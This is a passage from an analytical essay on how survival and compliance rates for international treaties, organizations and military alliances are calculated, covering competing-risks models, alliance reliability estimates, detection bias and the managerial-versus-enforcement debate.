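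His remaining reason is that scholars in this debate already treat durability and reliability as interchangeable, but they could all be making the same mistake. He cites one piece of better evidence, the political scientist Lisa Martin's observation that American allies have sometimes asked the United States to turn a long-standing executive agreement into a Senate treaty, as a sign of long-term commitment. Allies have a stake in judging American commitment correctly, but their requests are evidence of what they expected from the United States, not of how it behaved afterwards.

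Nyarko's result is therefore good evidence about how long American agreements remain in force. To use it as evidence of reliability, a forecaster would need to know that the agreements that last are also the ones parties comply with.

### Endings that are not failures

Replying to Nyarko in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objected that he had left out how long the parties meant an agreement to last, which she considered the most important influence on how long it does last. In her random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, more than half had a fixed term. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than Senate treaties to have one. Some of the gap Nyarko found could therefore come from agreements that ended on schedule.

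Many of his executive agreements were food-aid deals, under which the United States sold surplus crops to developing countries. Taiwan signed four in about a decade. Each lasted only a short time, and the two governments changed the goods and quantities every time. A survival study counts these as separate agreements that ended, while Koremenos sees one durable relationship that both sides kept adjusting.

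Her other main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to hold up prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers with growing harvests wanted room to expand. A fixed term made a deal possible because everyone knew the quotas would be renegotiated. The parties revised them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The United States eventually lost its reason for taking part, since prices had steadied, Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War was over. Koremenos compares this to a patient who stops going to hospital because a broken limb has healed.

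She does not show how much of Nyarko's gap would disappear if he allowed for intended duration. His controls for subject area probably account for part of that effect already, since food-aid deals fall under agriculture. But her objection applies to any survival rate in which all endings count the same.

Competing-risks models estimate a separate hazard for each kind of ending. If 100 agreements each have a 2% yearly chance of expiring on schedule or being replaced, and a 1% yearly chance that a party breaks them off, then after twenty years about 55 will still be in force, 30 will have expired or been replaced, and 15 will have collapsed. An all-causes survival rate combines the 45 endings, so it doesn't show how many were failures. A researcher who treats the 30 expired or replaced agreements as ordinary censored cases will estimate the twenty-year risk of collapse at 18% instead of 15%.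 The 18% would be right only if no agreement ever expired or was replaced, because an agreement that has already ended cannot collapse.

*Terminating Alliances* (2007), by Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun, takes this approach to military alliances. It separates alliances that a member abandoned early, in violation of the terms, from those that expired, served their purpose or were replaced by a new agreement. Abandonment became more likely after a change in a member's power or political institutions. There is no reason to expect the same changes to hasten a scheduled expiry, so a model that combined all endings would have made this effect harder to detect. The study's categories describe only how alliances end, not whether allies fight when called upon.

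For organizations, the survival rate depends heavily on what counts as an ending. Of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 218 dead organizations, 61 had a successor that took over some or all of their work, as the United Nations did from the League of Nations, and 40 merged with another body or were absorbed by one. Members dissolved 58, and 48 fell into disuse. Only four expired, in sharp contrast to Koremenos's sample, which suggests that states seldom put an end date on an organization. If replacements and mergers count as continuing, the share of organizations that ended falls from 39% to 21%.

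In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, security organizations had no clearly higher hazard than economic ones when she counted every ending, but their hazard was about 80% higher, a statistically significant difference, when she treated replacements and mergers as survival. Her explanation is that geopolitical upheaval removes the reason for a security organization, so nobody replaces it, while technical bodies often end in peacetime because members want to reorganise work they still need done.

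To forecast whether a particular treaty will be in force in ten years, a forecaster should count every ending, including planned ones, but to forecast whether cooperation will break down, they should not count replacements. Some endings are hard to classify, such as that of New START, which expired on schedule but without a successor.

### Organizations that exist but do little

An organization can also lose its function without ending. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 international organizations from 1948 to 2013, all of which aimed at free trade among their members. She classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. These appear to be shares of yearly observations, not of organizations, since an organization could move between categories.

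Gray coded each organization on activity and output. She measured activity using the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, and counted an organization as dead in any year the yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. She measured output by comparing trade among the organization's members with the prediction of a gravity model, a standard formula that estimates trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a shared language or border. She classed an organization as alive if it met and its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a zombie if it carried on but trade fell short.

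The test for life is lenient on activity, since one meeting a year is enough. Its measure of output, trade, is harder to interpret. Members may trade less than the formula predicts because of a war or bad roads, and more because of another agreement they all belong to. Gray recognises this and does not present the trade measure as the organization's effect. The measure also misses organizations that became effective in areas other than trade. ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States, made little progress on trade but later built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping arrangements.

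Gray's categories show that an organization can exist without being active, but the 38% figure does not transfer directly to treaties. An organization has salaries and rent to pay, so somebody must keep deciding to fund it. A treaty with no secretariat costs almost nothing to leave in place, so if anything, one would expect a larger share of such treaties to remain in force unused. Gray notes that these agreements would need different criteria.

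The studies by Nyarko, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Gray each yield a percentage that someone could quote as "the share that ended".

| | Nyarko | Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is counted | American agreements | International organizations | Economic organizations, year by year |
| Period | 1982–2012 | 1815–2015 | 1948–2013 |
| What "ended" means | Dropped from the State Department's list | Dissolved, expired, replaced, merged, or inactive for over ten years | Missing from the yearbook, or inactive that year |
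| Share | 20% | 39% | About 10% |

Gray's figure is the lowest partly because it counts years, whereas Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's counts organizations. If an organization ran for forty years and then lay inactive for ten, it would add forty living years and ten dead ones to Gray's data, but one death to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's.

Gray returned to the subject in an August 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University. She now distinguishes life, stagnation, change, and decline or death, and judges an organization's meetings and activities against its own past record. She argues that stagnation need not mean failure, because members who keep meeting can preserve an organization's legal authority and institutional memory until they want to use it again. The history of the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, partly supports her argument. It went eighteen years without a full meeting,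 then held one in 2012, after the Arab Spring. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that most organizations with no sign of activity for more than ten years stayed inactive. The two findings are compatible if revival depends on whether members still meet at all. A forecaster should therefore check whether a quiet organization still holds meetings before assuming it is dead.

### When a state leaves and the treaty stays

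The survival rates discussed so far are for whole agreements. A forecaster may care more about whether a particular state remains a party, which has its own hazard rate. In a treaty with many parties, the risk that one state leaves can differ widely from the risk that the treaty ends.

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel landmines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, citing the military threat from Russia, which borders all five. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the three Baltic states left in December 2025 and Finland and Poland left early in 2026. Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way, because a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the fighting is over. It instead announced a suspension, which the convention does not provide for.

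In a study of treaty survival, the convention counts as surviving because it is still in force, with about 160 parties. In a study of membership, five parties, or about 3%, gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, after a quarter of a century in which none had left. Averaged over the convention's whole life, that is roughly 0.1% per party per year. This average would have been a poor guide to 2025, when a shared threat led several neighbouring states to withdraw at once. It would also have understated the risk for the states closest to Russia, because nearly all the parties are far away from it. Not all of Russia's neighbours left, however, as Norway remained a party.

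Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found that about one in six withdrawals from international organizations was followed by the organization's death. The withdrawals did not necessarily cause those deaths, because members may leave an organization that is already failing. The figure also counts withdrawals rather than organizations, so an organization that lost ten members before closing would contribute ten cases, while one that lost a single member and survived would contribute one.

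Organizations with more members seem somewhat more likely to survive. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, each additional member was associated with a roughly 3% lower hazard, though she cautions that successful organizations attract members. Which state leaves may matter more than how many remain. If China withdrew from the accord Finke sketches between it and the NATO states, the treaty would stay in force with some thirty parties but would no longer limit the computing power used in China.

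## How compliance rates are calculated and why they disagree

Calculating a compliance rate requires more decisions than calculating a survival rate. Researchers have to choose whose conduct to score, against which obligation, how strictly and over what period, and these choices can change the rate more than the parties' behaviour does. Scholars have been calculating how often states keep their promises to military allies in wartime since at least 1980, and their answers range from less than a quarter of the time to three-quarters.

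### The choices behind a rate

Suppose an accord like Finke's, which limits computing power for training, has 33 parties, but only three of them have developers who train systems near the limit. In its first year those developers carry out 40 large training runs, and two of those runs, both in one country, exceed the limit by 3%. Eleven parties also file a compulsory annual report late. An analyst could calculate any of these rates from the same invented facts.

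| What the analyst scores | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Training limit, by party | 32 of 33, or 97% |
| Training limit, only parties with large training runs | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Training limit, by training run | 38 of 40, or 95% |
| Training limit, by training run, forgiving anything under 5% | 40 of 40, or 100% |
| Annual report, by party | 22 of 33, or 67% |

Parties with nothing to give up raise the first rate, as they do for the BWC. The two 67% rates are unrelated, and the number alone doesn't show whether it concerns dangerous training runs or late paperwork.

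Obligations also differ in how firmly they bind. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) explains that a single treaty can contain both hard law, which uses "must", and soft law, which uses "should". A state that ignores a "should" has not clearly violated anything, so an analyst who scores every clause will have many arguable cases.

How strictly to judge compliance is just as hard to settle. In her earlier review, Simmons quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who defined a violation as conduct that departs "significantly" from what the rule prescribes, but someone still has to decide how large a departure is significant. A yes-or-no score also gives a government that tried in good faith to meet a target and fell short the same mark as one that never tried.

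The length of the period can matter even more. If each of the three countries exceeds the training limit once, in a different year, then two of the three comply each year and the annual compliance rate is 67%. Measured over all three years, the rate is 0%, because every country has exceeded the limit once.

A limit on AI training applies all the time, so an analyst can score compliance every year. A promise to defend an ally requires action only when somebody attacks the ally, and counting each peaceful year as compliance would make nearly every alliance look close to 100% reliable. Most alliance researchers therefore count only the wars that require a member to act on its promise.

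### Why estimates of alliance reliability range so widely

The first statistical studies of whether states joined their allies in fighting, by Alan Sabrosky and by Randolph Siverson and Joel King, appeared in 1980 and covered wars up to 1965. Storm's 2023 report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, *Measuring alliance reliability*, gives their results as 27% and 23%.

These figures puzzled theorists, who could not see why governments would negotiate alliances that failed three times out of four. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, reread the treaties and found that many did not require what the earlier studies had tested. Some applied only to a war with a particular enemy or in a particular region, and others did not oblige the ally to fight at all. When they compared what each ally did with what it had promised, they found that alliances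 were reliable 74.5% of the time.

The compliance rate can triple without any state behaving differently. Suppose a state has an ally at war on 100 occasions and joins in on 25 of them. The early method gives a rate of 25%. A researcher then reads the treaties and finds that 50 of the 100 occasions did not count, because the treaty covered a different enemy or required only consultation. In the other 50, the state fought as promised in 22 cases, stayed neutral as promised in 16, and broke a promise to fight in 12. It therefore complied in 38 of 50 cases, or 76%. The rate rises because the researcher excludes the occasions when the treaty did not apply and counts promised neutrality as compliance.

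Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, put the compliance rate at about 75%, using detailed data on commitments between 1816 and 1944. This supports the earlier estimate less than an independent study would, because Leeds also led the earlier study, which covered nearly the same years and took the same approach. The 2003 article is more useful for identifying which states break commitments. Violations were more likely after a change in a state's power or policymaking process, and among major powers and non-democracies.

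Berkemeier and Fuhrmann then applied the approach of Leeds and colleagues to a longer period, 1816 to 2003, and found a lower overall compliance rate of 50%. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, reports that this rate was 66% before the Second World War and 22% after it. The 50% therefore averages two very different periods, and it would change if the sample contained more wars from one of them.

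Most of the drop from 74.5% to 50% comes from adding the later wars. But Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also found a lower rate, 66%, for roughly the same years as the 74.5% figure, so the two teams must have differed in which wars or alliances they included, or in how they decided that an ally had taken part. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann required at least 100 battle deaths or 1,000 troops. According to Storm, the earlier team's threshold is unclear.

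Storm's report lists 44 of Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's cases from 1945 onwards in which an ally had promised to fight. The allies honoured six of these promises, or 14%. This is lower than 22%, probably because the 22% includes promises of neutrality and non-aggression, which a state can keep by doing nothing.

The 44 cases come from only 20 wars, because the researchers counted each alliance separately. The Six-Day War of 1967 accounts for six cases, of which one was honoured, and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 accounts for three violations. If each war counted once, and counted as a success when at least one alliance was honoured, the rate would be 5 out of 20, or 25%.

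Small corrections also matter when there are so few successes. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann scored the alliance between Australia, New Zealand and the United States as violated in the Korean War because their source on wars did not list New Zealand as a participant, though a later edition does. Correcting this entry raises the rate from 14% to 16%.

The same case shows why it matters whether a researcher scores alliances or allies. Australia fought, so before the correction one of America's two partners counted as having kept its promise. That is 50% compliance if each ally is scored separately, but a failure if the alliance is scored as a whole. The difference grows with the number of members. If seven of the other nine members of a ten-member alliance help the one under attack, 78% of the allies have complied, but the alliance has failed if the rule requires all of them to help.

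Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) provide the most recent estimate in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, using updated data and reporting results at both levels. They found that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. Reliability was lower after 1945, especially in multilateral alliances, but they trace the low multilateral figure to a small number of closely related cases.

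Storm's list includes the Arab League seven times, from the Suez war of 1956 to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, with a violation every time. But removing the League and every other large regional pact would raise the list's compliance rate only from 14% to 20%. The repeated cases therefore explain little of Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's low postwar figure, and the two teams probably disagree about smaller alliances as well.

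| Study | Years covered | Promises kept | Main choice behind the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky; Siverson and King | To 1965 | 27%; 23% | Allies had to join the war |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | 74.5% | Scored each ally against its own treaty |
| Leeds alone | 1816–1944 | About 75% | Same approach, detailed treaty data |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | 50% (66% before the war, 22% after) | Added wars after 1944 |
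| Chiba and colleagues | Two centuries | About two-thirds | Updated data and alternative coding rules |

An early manuscript of Leeds and Savun's study of how alliances end, *Premature Alliance Termination* (2006), followed 304 two-party alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. Violations ended 34% of them, members renegotiated another 25%, 16% lapsed after serving their purpose, and 11% ended when a member lost its independence. Subtracting the 34% from 100% gives 66%, which is coincidentally almost the same as the figure that Chiba and colleagues report. The 66% does not belong in this table because it measures the share of alliances that a violation did not end. It includes alliances that never faced a war, and would also include any that survived a broken promise.

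### The American record and the Taiwan crisis of 1958

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rules imply that the United States has not kept any promise to defend an ally since 1945. Storm checked the ten cases that involved an American alliance and removed those in which the treaty did not apply or the United States was itself the country needing help. For example, Storm removed India's 1971 attack on Pakistan because the United States had agreed to fight only communist aggression under SEATO, the Southeast Asian alliance. The five remaining cases were all coded as violations.

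Two of the five concern the same short war between Honduras and El Salvador in 1969. Both countries were American allies under two regional treaties. The United States could not have complied by going to war, because fighting for either country would have meant fighting against the other, which also counts as a violation.

The 1958 crisis is a better test. That August, China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, two Taiwanese-held island groups just off its coast. The United States sent Taiwan artillery and air-to-air missiles, and its forces escorted supply boats. Taiwan won most of the air battles, which helped break the blockade, and China declared a ceasefire in October, though it later resumed shelling on odd-numbered days. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann coded the American response as a broken promise because the United States did not enter the war.

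The treaty required each party only to "act to meet the common danger" by its own constitutional processes. Almost every two-party American defence treaty contains similar wording, which Eisenhower's government favoured for its flexibility. Correcting for what each treaty required raised the early estimates, so a closer reading of the clauses would probably raise the postwar ones too. Storm could have taken this argument further, but she concludes that the treaty and the official statements around it probably did commit the United States to use force if necessary. She mainly objects that a yes-or-no score does not count help short of war.

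If a researcher counted the help in 1958 as enough, the American compliance rate would rise from 0% to 20%. That rate is too unstable to use as a base rate, because a single judgment can change it by 20 points.

### Alliances that nobody attacks

Storm objects more broadly that alliances that deter war are never counted. An attacker would rather fight a country whose allies won't defend it. If attackers can tell which alliances are weak, wars will test those alliances more often, and the recorded compliance rate will be lower than the true one. Long's *A Winning Proposition?* traces this argument to the political scientist Alastair Smith, who used it to explain why alliances fail more often than theory predicts.

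Suppose that 80 out of 100 alliances would hold in a war and 20 would not. Attackers challenge 5% of the reliable alliances and 40% of the unreliable ones, so four reliable alliances and eight unreliable ones are tested. Researchers therefore observe a fulfilment rate of 4 in 12, or 33%, although 80% of the alliances are reliable. If attackers couldn't tell the two kinds apart and challenged both at the same rate, researchers would observe a fulfilment rate of 80%.

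There is some evidence that this problem grew after 1945. Storm found that wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944, but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. Wars between states became rarer while alliances multiplied. NATO is not among the tested cases because it has invoked its mutual defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the attackers were not a state. However, a smaller sample is biased in this way only if attackers tend to choose weak alliances, which is hard to show because nobody knows how the untested alliances would have performed.

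Alliances whose members were never attacked are better left out of the compliance rate, because their promises to fight have been neither kept nor broken. The rate should be labelled as the share of promises kept once an attack has happened. Storm suggests counting deterrence as a form of reliability, but deterrence is an effect of the alliance, which is a separate question from compliance. A country may also be left alone because no neighbour wanted to invade it.

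If an ally has a 2% chance of being attacked in the next ten years, and its partners would honour the alliance in 22% of attacks, its chance of being attacked and then abandoned is 0.02 × 0.78, or about 1.6%. The 78% failure rate applies only to a country that is already under attack.

### Violations that nobody records

Alliance researchers can easily tell whether a country sent troops to help its ally. But governments can often break arms control, pollution or fishing agreements in secret, so the recorded compliance rates for these agreements depend on how well others can detect violations.

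Let *c* be the true compliance rate and *d* the detection probability. For now, suppose that nobody makes false accusations. The share of cases that are violations is 1 − c, and monitors record a fraction *d* of them. Everything else goes into the record as compliance, including the violations that monitors missed. Recorded compliance, *r*, is therefore

r = 1 − (1 − c)d

If parties comply in 70% of cases and monitors catch 40% of the violations, recorded compliance is 1 − 0.30 × 0.4, or 88%. If better inspections raise detection to 90%, recorded compliance falls to 73%, even though the parties' behavior hasn't changed. For the same reason, recorded rates alone cannot show whether compliance is higher under a treaty with inspectors, such as the INF Treaty, than under one without them, such as the BWC.

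Inspections may also improve compliance. Simmons describes a theory by the political scientist Xinyuan Dai in which monitoring gives voters the information to punish a government that breaks its commitments. But the recorded rate rises only if the improvement is large. In the example, true compliance would have to rise from 70% to about 87% just to keep the recorded rate at 88%. If inspections raised true compliance from 70% to only 80%, the recorded rate would fall from 88% to 82%, and a critic could cite the fall as proof that the treaty was failing.

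Rearranging the formula gives true compliance from the recorded rate:

c = 1 − (1 − r)/d

The table applies this to a recorded rate of 88%.

| Assumed detection probability | Implied true compliance |
|---|---|
| 90% | 87% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 12% | 0% |

The detection rate, *d*, cannot be below 12%, because monitors would then have recorded violations in fewer than 12% of cases even if every party had cheated. Above 12%, the estimated compliance rate depends heavily on *d*, especially when *d* is low. Lowering the assumed *d* from 90% to 60% reduces the estimate by only seven percentage points, while lowering it from 40% to 20% reduces the estimate by thirty.

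Using the average of several plausible detection rates overstates compliance. Suppose the recorded violation rate is 12%, and an analyst thinks the detection rate is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. The analyst might use the average, 40%, and report true compliance of 70%. But the two possible detection rates imply compliance of 40% and 80%, which average 60%. The average is lower because the 20% detection rate reduces the estimate by 30 points, while the 60% rate raises it by only 10.

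Chance adds further error. If the 88% comes from 50 cases with six recorded violations, its usual 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Correcting for detection also divides that margin by *d*, which widens it to about 22 points at 40% detection. The estimate of 70% could then range from the high forties to the low nineties, even if the analyst knows *d* exactly.

Data from two independent monitors can sometimes replace a guess about the detection probability with an estimate. Suppose satellites reveal 15 violations, and inspectors on the ground had found 10 of them. The inspectors' detection probability is then about 67%, so if they found 20 violations in all, the true total is about 30. The method fails when both monitors find the easy cases and miss the same hidden ones, which is likely when a government is trying to conceal a programme. It then overestimates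 the detection probability and so underestimates the number of violations.

Detection also improves with time, as it did for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Recent years therefore tend to look more compliant than they were, and a rising compliance rate may partly reflect violations that nobody has discovered yet.

### Who decides that a violation occurred

In the alliance studies, the researchers themselves decided who had kept a promise. They published their rules, so Storm could review the cases and dispute their decisions. For most other treaties, researchers rely on verdicts from governments, treaty bodies or courts, each of which sees a different part of the parties' conduct.

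Rival governments have both the intelligence services to find each other's violations and a reason to look for them. They have less reason to investigate their allies. Suppose that two groups of states each comply 70% of the time, and that the United States detects 80% of its rivals' violations but only 20% of its allies'. It would record 76% compliance among its rivals and 94% among its allies. A researcher using these records might wrongly conclude that American allies comply more often, because the United States misses more of their violations.

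Rivals may also accuse a state that has complied, by mistake or on purpose. If *f* is the chance of this happening to a compliant party, the formula becomes

r = c(1 − f) + (1 − c)(1 − d)

and solving it for true compliance gives c = (r − 1 + d)/(d − f), as long as monitors are more likely to accuse a violator than a compliant party. With a recorded rate of 88% and detection of 40%, a false accusation rate of only 5% raises the estimate of true compliance from 70% to 80%. In 100 such cases, monitors would catch 8 of the 20 violators and wrongly accuse 4 of the 80 compliant states, so a third of the accusations would be false. Outsiders can rarely check which third. When two rivals accuse each other, as the United States and Russia did over the INF Treaty, a researcher who accepts both claims gets a compliance rate of zero, and one who accepts neither gets 100%.

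Treaty bodies, the committees and secretariats that states set up to oversee an agreement, have less reason to favour one party. Simmons credits international organisations, government agencies and teams of scholars with greatly expanding compliance data in the years before 2010. But many treaty bodies depend on governments' reports about their own compliance. If 60 parties out of 100 file reports and 57 of those show compliance, the rate is 95% of the parties that reported and 57% of all parties. Using the first figure for all parties means assuming that the 40 that didn't report comply at the same rate, and using the second means assuming that none of them comply. Some of the 40 probably lack the staff to report, while others may be hiding violations.

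Courts and arbitration panels usually produce the clearest findings because they examine evidence from both sides and give reasons, but they decide few cases. According to Simmons's earlier review, the International Court of Justice decided about one contested case a year during the Cold War, and its record docket in 1995 held only 13. Governments have traditionally wanted to judge their own conduct, and those that agree to go to court are likely to be the ones already willing to make concessions. A compliance rate based on court cases therefore omits most disputes, probably including the most stubborn ones.

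Court records also make it easy to confuse obeying a treaty with obeying a ruling. Simmons, using the legal scholar Roger Fisher's terms, calls these first-order and second-order compliance. Second-order compliance is easier to measure because each ruling sets out what a particular government must do, and the number of rulings provides the denominator. A state that loses ten cases and carries out all ten judgments has a second-order compliance rate of 100%, even though it broke the treaty ten times.

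## Why high compliance can go with little effect, and low compliance with much

Even a perfectly measured compliance rate would not show how much a treaty changed states' behavior. Since the early 1990s, scholars have argued about why states seem to comply with most treaties. Some think states generally try to keep their promises, and others think states mostly promise what they were going to do anyway. If the second view is closer to the truth, the record of past treaties is a poor guide for forecasting compliance with a more demanding one.

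### The managerial view

Chayes and Chayes gave the best-known statement of the optimistic view in *On Compliance* (1993). They did not claim to have measured compliance, and they doubted that anyone could calculate a general rate. They asked how an analyst would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

They assumed instead that states tend to comply, and gave reasons for it. Officials have little time to reassess whether each obligation is worth keeping, so they follow the rule by default. States need not sign treaties that go against their interests, and governments spend years negotiating terms that suit them. Governments also feel some duty to obey law they have accepted.

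On this view, few violations are deliberate. Many come from ambiguous wording. Chayes and Chayes thought that nearly all the arms control violations the United States alleged against the Soviet Union were open to argument, except the one about the Krasnoyarsk radar. Other violations come from a lack of capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption as required. Most of the rest were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the data. Compliance also takes time. A government that promises to cut sulphur emissions has to pass laws and then change what power stations and drivers do, so an analyst who checks too early will find only partial compliance.

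If these are the usual causes, punishment will not help much. Chayes and Chayes recommended improving how disputes are settled, giving money and technical help to states that need it, and making each party's actions more open to view. Other governments can then keep asking a suspected violator to explain itself until it runs out of excuses and must either comply or openly defy the treaty. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who studied oil pollution from ships, argued that retaliation is hard to confine to the violator, because breaking the treaty in return also harms the parties that kept it. Oran Young concluded that enforcement provisions were of little use in international society.

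Political scientists call this the managerial view because it treats violations as problems to manage. Its supporters do not expect perfect compliance. Chayes and Chayes compared treaties to American speed limits, which most drivers exceed by a few miles an hour without much objection from the police or the public.

### The orchestra that plays easier music

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but thought the managerial school had drawn the wrong lesson from it. They described a school board member who doubts that budget cuts harm school music. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either district and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in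 her district have probably switched to easier pieces, playing Haydn instead of Mahler, to avoid embarrassing themselves.

Governments seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect the parties to break, so most existing treaties are ones that the parties thought they could keep. A high compliance rate could mean either that states would keep almost any promise without a threat of punishment or that they make only the promises that need no threat. The record can't show which is true, because the treaties that would test it do not exist.

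Chayes and Chayes partly agreed. They noted that governments may refuse strict rules if they doubt that others will comply, and that negotiators then settle for a looser text, which they saw as a possible first step towards a stricter one. To support their claim that wilful violation is rare, they cited a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane. He found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of whether to comply. This finding fits the opposing argument at least as well, since a country that seldom finds its commitments inconvenient has probably not promised much.

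To compare treaties fairly, a researcher needs to know how hard each one is to keep. Downs and colleagues proposed to measure this by depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For a pollution treaty, depth is the difference between the emissions expected without the treaty and the limit it sets. Depth depends on what the treaty requires, whether or not the parties comply.

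Depth is hard to measure because it depends on what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggested comparing against either the situation at signing or the trend before it, and admitted that both were crude. The two methods can give very different answers. If emissions are 100 at signing and have been rising by 3 a year, a treaty that limits them to 100 in five years' time has a depth of zero by the first method and 15 by the second. Depth also doesn't account for how much cooperation was possible, so a treaty that secures all of a small available improvement will still look shallow.

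### How much punishment a tariff treaty needs

Downs and colleagues used a model of two trading countries to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Each country charges a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both would gain if they cut tariffs together, but each would gain even more, for a while, by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut, which makes this a prisoners' dilemma. The countries sign a treaty that commits them to the same percentage cut. If one cheats, the only punishment is that both go back to high tariffs for a set number of periods.

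Let *B* be what the treaty is worth to each country in one period, and *G* the extra gain from cheating for one period. The model values each period's benefits at 95% of those of the period before. A punishment lasting *n* periods therefore costs the cheater

B × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

and the treaty holds if this is at least as large as G. One period of punishment costs 0.95B, two periods cost about 1.85B, and punishment that never ends costs 19B.

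Deeper cuts raise both the benefit of the treaty (B) and the gain from cheating (G), but G rises faster. In the formula that Downs and colleagues use for tariffs, doubling the cut near the starting level quadruples G but only roughly doubles B. Sustaining a 5% cut already takes two periods of punishment. Even endless punishment can sustain a cut of at most 37.19%, which would lower each tariff from 100% to about 63%. Beyond that, G exceeds 19B, and the threat of losing the treaty is no longer enough to prevent cheating.

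The 37% depends on the values chosen for the example and is not an estimate of how far real countries can cut tariffs. More generally, the required punishment grows with depth, but only where a party can gain by cheating. When states agree on common procedures for emergencies at sea, for instance, nobody benefits from following different ones. Downs and colleagues conceded that their argument would fail if most important treaties were of this kind, as the managerial school tends to assume.

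### Evidence from arms control, trade and pollution

If the managerial school is right, there should be many treaties that required large changes, had no enforcement provisions and still worked. Downs and colleagues looked for them among American arms control agreements since 1945 and found few. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those under construction. SALT II let each side increase its land-based multiple-warhead missiles by 40% and its total nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%.

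The INF Treaty, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the START I treaty of 1991 are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. START I, for example, cut nuclear warheads by about 40%. They partly accepted that these were deep agreements with little enforcement, but argued that the treaties might look deeper than they were because they are usually judged against the behaviour of the Soviet Union, which had since collapsed. They thought this was as misleading as judging NATO's effect by comparing Germany during the Second World War with Germany after it.

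This argument is stronger for START I than for the INF Treaty, under which both sides had destroyed their missiles before the Soviet Union broke up. A defender of the enforcement view could reply that either side could have punished cheating by rebuilding its missiles, even though the treaty does not provide for this. But almost any arms treaty carries that threat, so if it counts as enforcement, it is hard to see what evidence could support the managerial school.

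The Montreal Protocol's effect is disputed. Downs and colleagues cited economists who had concluded that the treaty mainly formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and they pointed out that most of the cuts came before ratification. The timing does not prove that the treaty had no effect, since companies may have made cuts because they expected the treaty.

Trade provides a better test because governments tightened the rules of a single regime over several decades. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once in nearly fifty years. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. Downs and colleagues concluded from the negotiations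 that states would not have accepted the deeper commitments without stronger enforcement.

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reported a statistical test of the same idea. He and two colleagues examined fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten provided for specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. The researchers scored each agreement for depth and enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two.

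The correlation is strong, but the test measured depth by how much conduct had changed since each agreement began, rather than by how much change the agreement required. A demanding treaty that everyone ignored would therefore count as shallow. A treaty could also count as deep because of changes it did not cause, such as the fall in pollution when Soviet industry collapsed. The result shows that large improvements tended to follow agreements with stronger enforcement, but not that demanding treaties fail without such enforcement.

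Downs also answered the managerial point that states rarely punish violations. Punishment would be just as rare if enforcement were very effective as if it were useless, because states don't have to carry out threats that work.

The two schools also disagree about why states break treaties. Downs and colleagues pointed to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each 20% larger than announced. Lack of capacity can't explain that, because a larger ship takes more steel and money to build. But Downs and colleagues picked such cases as counterexamples, not as typical violations, so the cases disprove only the claim that deliberate cheating hardly matters.

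Both schools cite the treaties on oil pollution from tankers as support. From 1954 these treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where nobody could easily check, and actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require new tankers to keep ballast water and oil in separate tanks, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes attributed the rise to a rule that inspectors could easily check. Downs and colleagues stressed that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost the owner about $20,000 a day. The two changes came together, so the case can't show which mattered more, but it shows that compliance can depend heavily on how negotiators write an obligation, even when the states and the problem stay the same.

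### Whaling quotas

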